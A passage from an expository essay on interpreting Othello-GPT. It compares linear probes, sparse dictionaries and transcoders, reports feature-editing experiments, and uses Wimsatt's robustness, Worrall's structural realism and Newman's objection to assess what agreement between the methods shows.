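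Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who reviewed the work, also cautioned that in their experience, features in dictionaries this dense, with about 60 to 100 active at a time, tend to have several meanings at low activations. A feature that clearly represents "D3 is white" on its strongest examples might represent something else when it is only weakly active in the game under study. They suggested measuring each feature's specificity and sensitivity, and repeating the analysis with sparser dictionaries, which might better predict the effects of removing features.

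### What the traces add to probes

Researchers could use probe directions to calculate how much an MLP contributed to "C4 is theirs", but they had to match its neurons to properties they had already labelled to find out what it had responded to. Dictionary features split the output of each part of the model into pieces that researchers can examine separately and trace further back.

Some of these features capture properties that nobody had thought to label, such as the six-square pattern in layer 2. Those six squares have 3^6 = 729 possible combinations of states, and the board has millions of other sets of six, so nobody would have trained a probe for that pattern. The early features for a move that flips a disc in a particular direction are another example, because the "flipped" probes of Nanda and colleagues do not show the direction. It is less certain that the network represents such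 a pattern as a unit, because a sparsity penalty can produce combined features even when the network stores the squares separately.

A trace can also start at any point, such as a move's score, an attention score or a feature in the middle of the network. Researchers do not have to choose a property of the board first, but they still have to interpret what they find.

Probe directions can serve as starting points too. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which does not study Othello, begins with the score of a linear probe,

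$$S_{\bar\theta}(x_\ell) = \bar\theta^{\top} x_\ell,$$

and traces it back through sparse features to see what makes a concept readable on a particular input. Applied to Othello-GPT, this would start from a direction whose meaning researchers have verified on labelled boards, and use dictionary features only for the steps for which no labels exist.

### Transcoders

The main weakness of ADC is that its links depend on the input. A neuron's gate may be open in one game and closed in another, so a feature that contributes strongly to the flip of C4 in one game might contribute nothing in the next. The same research group addressed this a few months later. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, replaced each MLP with a transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it receives the MLP's input $x$ and learns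 to predict the MLP's output $y$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{y} = W_D f, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The encoder applies a linear map to the residual stream, so an earlier feature with decoder direction $d_k$ and activation $c_k$ contributes exactly $c_k\,(e_Y \cdot d_k)$ to transcoder feature $Y$ before the ReLU, where $e_Y$ is $Y$'s encoder direction. The dot product is the same for every input. The ReLU is no longer applied between the two features and only determines whether $Y$ is active.

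In the resulting graph, the target's activation equals the sum of the attributions to the starting points, so researchers can calculate how much of the target a simplified circuit explains. The six-square example lacks this figure. But the trace describes the transcoder, not the original MLP. Wherever the two differ, the graph contains an error term that researchers cannot trace further or interpret. Ge and colleagues tested the method on the language model GPT-2 Small, not on Othello.

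Transcoders do not replace the attention layers, which is a problem when several heads share a task, as heads 6 and 7 did for one disc in the flip circuit. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) also replaces the attention layers, in a network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Its substitute splits attention into many small units that each pass on a single number, so they can serve as features like those of a transcoder.

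### Later traces in Othello

Two later projects applied transcoders to Othello on a 6×6 board. In one, an independent researcher trained a three-layer network with about 600,000 parameters. Its top prediction was legal 99.3% of the time. The researcher then built a graph of its features from the weights alone, measuring the strength of each link by the dot product between one feature's decoder direction and another's encoder direction.

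The researcher traced the choice of moves as well as the computation of the board. Following the strongest links backwards from the score for the corner A1, the researcher found a feature for the pattern "A1 is empty, A2 is theirs, A3 is mine". A similar feature responded to the same pattern along the other edge. A later feature combined the two and was active on boards where A1 was legal for either reason.

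The graph also contained a feature that was active when A1 was legal but lowered its score, except before the last move of the game. The researcher found similar features for other squares and suspected that they even out the probabilities of the legal moves. These features resemble the last-layer neurons in the larger network that made their corresponding moves more probable when removed. However, links calculated from weights show only what one feature could contribute to another. Two strongly linked features may never be active in the same game. The researcher left patching tests to future work.

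The second project, Zhang's (2026) master's thesis *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, did intervene on features. Zhang trained a network with six layers and 128 dimensions that predicted legal moves with 99.62% accuracy. Zhang then trained a transcoder for each MLP and a sparse autoencoder for the residual stream after each layer, each with 8,192 features. Putting any one of them into the network left its accuracy at 99.3% or above.

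Zhang changed feature activations in six experiments, all in the same 32-move game. The table shows five of them, with probabilities in percent and layers counted from zero.

| Edit | Probability measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 transcoder: swap the features for the actual latest move and another move | A move legal only after the other move | 0.05 | 14.1 |
| Layer 0 transcoder: turn off "this square has not been played", at one move | A move on that square | 40.5 | 21.4 |
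| Layer 1 transcoder: turn off a feature with a complex rule | All legal moves | 75.1 | 91.4 |
| Layer 4 transcoder: turn off nine features for one opposing disc | A move legal only if that disc is absent or changes owner | 0.02 | 7.4 |
| Layer 4 autoencoder: turn off ten features for one opposing disc | Moves legal only if that disc is absent or changes owner | 20.0 | 34.1 |

The swap in the first row gives the clearest result. It also reduced the probability of the moves that were legal only after the real move from 12.7% to 0.2%, so the network responded almost as if the other move had been played.

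The last two rows are the closest to the edits that Nanda and colleagues made with probe directions, and the feature edits worked only partly. The transcoder edit in layer 4 reduced the share of total probability on moves that were legal only on the real board from 25.7% to 21.8%. Edits along probe directions left almost no errors among the top predictions.

The type of edit, rather than the features themselves, may explain this. Turning off a feature for an opposing disc removes evidence for that disc without specifying whether the square should be empty or belong to the other player, whereas a probe edit pushes the activation towards a particular state. A transcoder edit also changes only one MLP's output, so any information about the disc from earlier layers stays in the residual stream. The same edit in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect, which Zhang attributes to redundant features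 or to later layers restoring the information.

Turning off an unrelated feature as a control changed little, which suggests that the effects are specific. But in the transcoder experiment, the edit turned off nine features and the control only one. The experiments used a single game and individually chosen features, so they show that dictionary features can affect predictions in the expected way, but not how reliably they do. Zhang notes that large-scale tests are difficult because each feature is active in only a small share of games.

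Zhang also examined how many features are interpretable enough to use in a circuit. For each feature, Zhang fitted a decision tree to about 700 yes/no descriptions of the game, including the board, recent moves and flipped discs. The trees predicted when a feature was active with an F1 score above 0.99 for 58.1% of transcoder features in layer 0, but only 1.8% in layer 5. For autoencoder features, the share fell from 35.8% to 6.8%. Zhang concludes that complete circuit tracing is "currently impossible" in this network, because a circuit needs interpretable features at every depth.

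The decline depends heavily on the threshold. The share of transcoder features with an F1 score above 0.90 falls only from 85% in layer 0 to 71% in layer 5, although many of the trees in the last layer are too deep to read as simple rules. The scores may also be too high, because Zhang sampled equal numbers of active and inactive positions. A tree that classifies 90% of each group correctly would have an F1 score of 0.90 on such a sample, but if the feature is active at 1% of real positions, only about 8% of the tree's positive predictions on real positions would be correct.

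For 13% of the transcoder features and 20% of the autoencoder features, the more flexible classifiers, a single tree and a random forest of 100 trees, also failed to reach 0.90. Zhang takes this as a sign that the 700 descriptions lack the right concepts. Dictionaries thus produce candidates for the unnamed quantities in the network, but a researcher still has to think of the right description to name them.

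## What agreement between the two methods can show

Linear probes and dictionaries both recover the board from Othello-GPT's activations, and both seem to describe a disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move. This agreement may be evidence that the description comes from the network, since two different methods would be unlikely to produce the same artifact. The strength of that evidence depends on how different the methods are and on what counts as the same description.

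Philosophers of science have debated both questions, but the Othello researchers seldom refer to this work. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) defines a world model as a mapping of a world, "ideally a homomorphism" (one that preserves structure), and connects its results to the problem of how symbols get their meaning. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) calls the linear board representation "robust rather than idiosyncratic". Neither paper cites William Wimsatt, John Worrall or Max Newman, whose arguments are most relevant to the comparison, so applying those arguments to Othello-GPT goes beyond what either paper claims.

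### Results that survive a change of method

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if several independent ways of measuring, identifying or deriving it agree. In one of his examples, we find the edges of a table in the same place by sight and by touch, and an illusion that fooled both senses in the same way would be very rare. He describes four steps in robustness analysis: examining various independent processes, looking for what stays the same across them, finding out what the agreement depends on, and explaining any disagreement.

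Some simple probability shows why independence matters. If each of $m$ independent methods fails with probability $p_0$, they all fail with probability

$$p = p_0^{\,m}$$

Suppose a probe and a dictionary each have a 10% chance of showing a structure that the network does not have. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. If instead half of each method's risk comes from a shared assumption that misleads both whenever it is false, that chance is about 5.3%. Adding more methods that rely on the same assumption cannot bring the chance that all of them are wrong below 5%.

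Wimsatt's main warning comes from evolutionary biology. In 1978 Michael Wade reviewed twelve mathematical models of group selection, in which natural selection acts on whole groups. Nearly all implied that group selection should rarely matter, but Wade's own experiments with flour beetles showed strong effects. He found five unrealistic assumptions common in the models, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model included at least three, and five models included all five. Much of the agreement that had made the models seem to confirm one another came from these assumptions.

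### How independent the methods are

The main difference between the two methods is that only the probes are trained on board labels. Those labels might lead a probe to impose a pattern that the activations don't have. Dictionary features that track a disc's owner are evidence against this.

In other respects the methods are more similar than they look, because both read activations along straight directions. A dictionary feature is active when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so a single feature, like a linear probe, cannot work out a disc's absolute colour from its owner and the turn. If both methods find "mine" and "theirs", they therefore agree about which code is linear. Both could easily miss anything the network also stores in a nonlinear form, and both could pick up the same by-product that the network never uses.

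The studies also share materials. Many use Li and colleagues' published weights, so agreement between two methods may hold only for that one network. The choice of layer is not independent either. Karvonen and colleagues trained their dictionaries on activations after the sixth layer and noted that linear probes were accurate there. In the March 2024 count, the dictionary and the probes were trained on the same layer, which was chosen on Nanda's advice.

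The dictionary results depend on the probe results most strongly in how features are scored. Researchers looked for features that matched "mine", "theirs" and "empty" because probes had already shown that these labels work. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions", and that a different way of reconstructing the board from the features might give qualitatively different results. They also report that many of their features reflect surface properties of the input, such as whether a certain move has occurred. The agreement between the methods therefore concerns the features researchers looked for, which may be a small part of what the dictionary learned.

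One way to assess agreement between two methods is to ask which rival explanations the second rules out, rather than whether the methods are independent overall. Jonah Schupbach proposed this kind of account of robustness in 2018, and *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines its limits when scientists compare theoretical models. The approach seems to suit Othello-GPT well. Finding the pattern with dictionaries trained without labels counts against the explanation that labels created it. The failure of linear black/white probes counts against the idea that any sensible label would have worked. But adding a dictionary to a probe does not rule out that the pattern is a by-product the model doesn't use to choose moves. Editing activations along the pattern's direction can rule this out, because editing a by-product should not change the moves.

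### What stays the same when the description changes

Even if the methods are independent enough, they only partly agree. A probe has a direction for each state of each square, while many dictionary features seem to represent something more specific, such as a group of discs. Whether this counts as agreement depends on whether the two descriptions must have the same units.

Structural realism addresses a similar problem in the history of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, John Worrall introduced it into the current debate in 1989 to accommodate two conflicting arguments. One is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. The other is that scientists have abandoned many successful theories, so they will probably abandon today's too. Worrall answers that later theories tend to keep the structure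 of earlier ones, especially their equations, and replace the account of what the equations are about.

His main example is light. In the 1820s, Augustin Fresnel derived equations for how much light a surface reflects and how much it lets through. He thought light was a vibration in a material medium, the ether. James Clerk Maxwell later described light as vibrating electric and magnetic fields. Physicists eventually gave up the ether, but Fresnel's equations follow from Maxwell's theory and are still in use.

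The description of Othello-GPT's code changed in a similar way between 2022 and 2023. Researchers first described it as a nonlinear code for black and white, then as a linear code for "mine" and "theirs". Each description translates into the other, and editing the activations according to either one produces the right moves. The earlier description was wrong about which quantities the network stores along their own directions, but it was right that the activations distinguish different boards and that the moves depend on those activations.

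Dictionaries change the units of description again. As with the probes, a simple rule recovers the board from a good dictionary's features, even where no single feature stands for a square. A structural realist might consider this shared result the important finding.

The analogy is limited, though. Structural realists usually hold that we can know only structure, because we have access to unobservable things only through theories about them. But in Othello-GPT, edits along a single square's direction provide evidence about the units themselves that agreement between two descriptions cannot.

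### The argument over ontology

In March 2024, the count of 9 good features among 180 board properties started an online discussion about whether dictionaries should find single squares. One commenter expected features for legal moves but saw no clear reason why features should classify the board as probes do. "You don't get to pick the ontology," the commenter wrote, where "ontology" means the set of things that the network treats as units. On this view, if a dictionary lacks the 180 properties that a researcher listed in advance, the result may show only that the list was wrong.

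The team replied that the result was interesting for this reason. Othello-GPT might have one description of the board that people can understand and another that is alien. A dictionary might then produce many interpretable features and still miss the description people would recognise. The team wanted a counterexample to the assumption that a method which finds interpretable features will also find a human-readable description if one exists. They worried that the same thing could happen when researchers try to interpret a much more powerful AI system.

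Probes and edits support the team's premise that the network represents single squares. It is less certain that their dictionary described the network well in terms other than single squares. The dictionary left 17% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and the team had not tested how well the network predicted moves when the dictionary's reconstruction replaced the real activation. The unexplained part could have contained information about some squares. If so, the dictionary was inaccurate, and the result provides little evidence about alternative ontologies.

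The commenter also predicted that if the sparsity penalty leads a dictionary to learn combinations of squares, several features together should classify the board well even where single features do not. The team agreed that someone should check this. Later that year, Karvonen and colleagues published a board reconstruction score that comes close to such a test, and their best dictionary passed it. They combined features by a fixed rule, whereas the commenter had suggested training small probes on the features.

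This result partly addresses the team's worry. A good dictionary loses little information about the board, so researchers can still recover the human-readable description. But they need labels to do so, because without the true boards they would not know which features to combine, or that squares were the right thing to look for.

Wimsatt gives an example that suits the team's side. Scientists combined many images of Mars so that random noise would average out and constant features would stand out. This also removed the moon Deimos, because it was in a different place in each image. The scientists knew Deimos was there, so they adjusted the program to bring it back. Similarly, in Othello-GPT, people noticed that the dictionary lacked features for the squares only because probes had already found them.

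Wimsatt also argues that disagreement can be as useful as agreement. If two instruments meant to measure the same thing give different results, either they are measuring different things or one of them distorts what it measures, and we learn about the instruments by finding out which. For example, the follow-up dictionary tests that raised the count from 9 to 33 showed that the choice of method had caused part of the disagreement.

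The commenter's slogan also applies to dictionaries. The sparsity penalty can favour features that represent combinations, so a researcher who relies on the dictionary is using categories determined by the penalty, and these are not obviously the ones the network uses either.

### Newman's objection

Agreement on structure can be enough only if structures can also disagree. Newman argued that Bertrand Russell's version of structural realism fails this test. Russell held in 1927 that we can know only the structure of the physical world. For him, two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired off so that a relation in one holds exactly where a corresponding relation holds in the other, whatever those relations are.

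Newman pointed out in 1928 that this makes structure too easy to find, because in logic any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation. For example, the pairs (spoon, river), (spoon, moon) and (river, moon) have the same structure as the ordering first, second, third, although nothing in the world puts the three objects in that order. If we claim only that some relation with a given structure exists among a set of objects, we claim little more than that there are enough objects.

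Frigg and Votsis (2011) treat Newman's charge that structural claims are trivial as the most notable objection to the view that we can know only structure. Votsis defends Russell in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, arguing that the charge does not show that structural claims are uninformative. Another response is to limit which relations count. Melia and Saatsi reject such a limit and instead add phrases like "it is physically necessary that" to the structural claim, but Yudell (2010) argues in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism* that their solution still needs the limit.

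The claim that Othello-GPT's activations contain the board can be true even if the network's weights are random, because some function turns an activation into the board as long as the activation still contains the full list of moves. The claim becomes informative only when researchers restrict the function, for example to one linear map per square that also works on new games. Researchers can also edit an activation to test whether the match between a direction and a square still holds when the activation changes.

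The objection also applies to dictionaries in another form, because with thousands of features to choose from, some feature might match any label. Coverage takes the best of up to 8,192 features at ten thresholds, or up to 81,920 yes/no classifiers for each property. If each classifier's outputs were random coin tosses, about 80 of the 81,920 would match any given label perfectly on ten positions. On 30 positions, the expected number of perfect matches would be less than 0.0001. Researchers test on about a thousand games, so pure coincidence is a minor problem.

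Features that track something related to the label are a greater problem. A search for the best match will pick such a feature if nothing better is available, as may have happened with the supposed features for stable discs. Comparison with a random network helps, because the same search with the same labels recovered almost none of the board from the random network.

This only partly answers Newman's objection. It shows that the board labels fit the trained network much better than they fit a random network, but not that they fit the trained network better than other labels would. Testing that would require keeping the same network and changing the labels.

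Chawla and colleagues did something close to this with probes. They invented variants of Othello and trained networks on pairs of games. In one variant, DelFlank, a move is legal next to any disc of the player's own colour, and captured discs disappear instead of turning over. Some move sequences are legal in both DelFlank and ordinary Othello but lead to different boards. For these sequences, probes on layer 5 of the network trained on both games predicted the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with about 67%. The activations therefore fit one set of board labels much better than the other, although the same moves determine both.

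The comparison is somewhat biased against DelFlank. Chawla and colleagues estimate that only about 19 games out of the 20 million in DelFlank's training set would still be legal in both games at move 10. Training therefore did little to make the network track the DelFlank board on such lists, and its probes were trained on almost none of them. For a dictionary, one could compute boards under rules that the network has never encountered and score the existing features against them, to measure how much of a good score could be obtained with any board-like label.

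### Agreement across networks

A second kind of agreement is between separately trained networks. If they learn the same representation, it is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5 and Mistral, to predict Othello moves. They then fitted a linear map from one model's last-decoder-layer activations to another's at the same point in the same game. In one version, they learned the map from 1,000 games with matching positions paired. In another, they used no pairs and trained the map to fool a classifier that predicts which model an activation came from. After mapping, the average cosine similarity between the two models' activations ranged from 0.69 to 0.97, depending on the models, the games and the method.

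Yuan and Søgaard conclude that the models learned highly similar "board features", but they did not align anything specific to the board. The models' activations at the same point in a game also have in common the move number, the latest move and the likely next moves, and one would expect the next moves to dominate the last layer. Yuan and Søgaard report no comparison with random networks, so it isn't clear how much similarity the mapping would produce by itself.

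The models in this comparison were also trained on only 20,000 games, and 24% to 38% of their top predictions on the synthetic data were illegal moves, compared with less than 0.1% after training on the full data. If models that often predict illegal moves have similar activations, the similarity may come from something simpler than an accurate board. For Bart and Mistral on synthetic games, the map learned without pairs scored 0.97 and the one learned with pairs only 0.79. This is surprising if the score measures how well matching positions line up, because the pairs should help with that.

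*MetaOthello* did align board directions, but within a single network. Chawla and colleagues used networks of Othello-GPT's size, each trained on ordinary Othello and one variant. In each network, they trained separate mine/theirs probes for the two games. They compared the 192 probe directions for one game with the corresponding directions for the other, before and after applying the rotation that best aligned the two sets.

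| Ordinary Othello compared with | Cosine before rotation | Cosine after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip (only the outermost two captured discs turn over) | about 0.95 in early and late layers | up to 0.05 higher |
| DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Iago (same rules, scrambled move tokens) | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Random directions | 0.03 | 0.68 |

The last row illustrates Newman's objection. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters, more than the 98,304 numbers in a set of probe directions, so even random directions can be brought fairly close together. A score of 0.68 would therefore not be evidence that the two methods agree. But a rotation doesn't change the angles within a set, so two sets can match almost perfectly only if those angles were already nearly the same.

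This makes Iago the clearest case of shared structure in these comparisons. The directions for "C3 is mine" in the two games are unrelated, but the relations among each game's directions are almost identical.

Chawla and colleagues also tested how the rotation affects the network's predictions. They fitted a single rotation to pairs of activations from the two games, pooled over all layers. On new games, they then rotated the activations for a list of ordinary Othello moves at one layer and let the network continue. When they did this at any of the first seven layers, the network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. At the last layer, the predictions got worse as the game went on, probably because no computation remained that could use the rotated board. Without the rotation, the predictions were much worse than uniform guessing.

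Two games can share a board format more easily within one network than across two, because the same weights process both games and a common format saves capacity. Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once and did not compare directions between separately trained networks. Their single-game networks still add to the evidence from probes, since the board could be recovered with linear probes using mine/theirs labels in ordinary Othello and in every variant.

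Yuan and Søgaard compared separate models, and Chawla and colleagues isolated the board, but neither study did both. An experiment could do so by aligning the probe directions of two networks trained from different random weights, with shuffled directions as a baseline. Researchers could do the same with the decoder directions of the networks' dictionaries. Probe directions can be matched by their labels, but dictionary features have no labels, so researchers would first have to pair them by the positions on which they are active.
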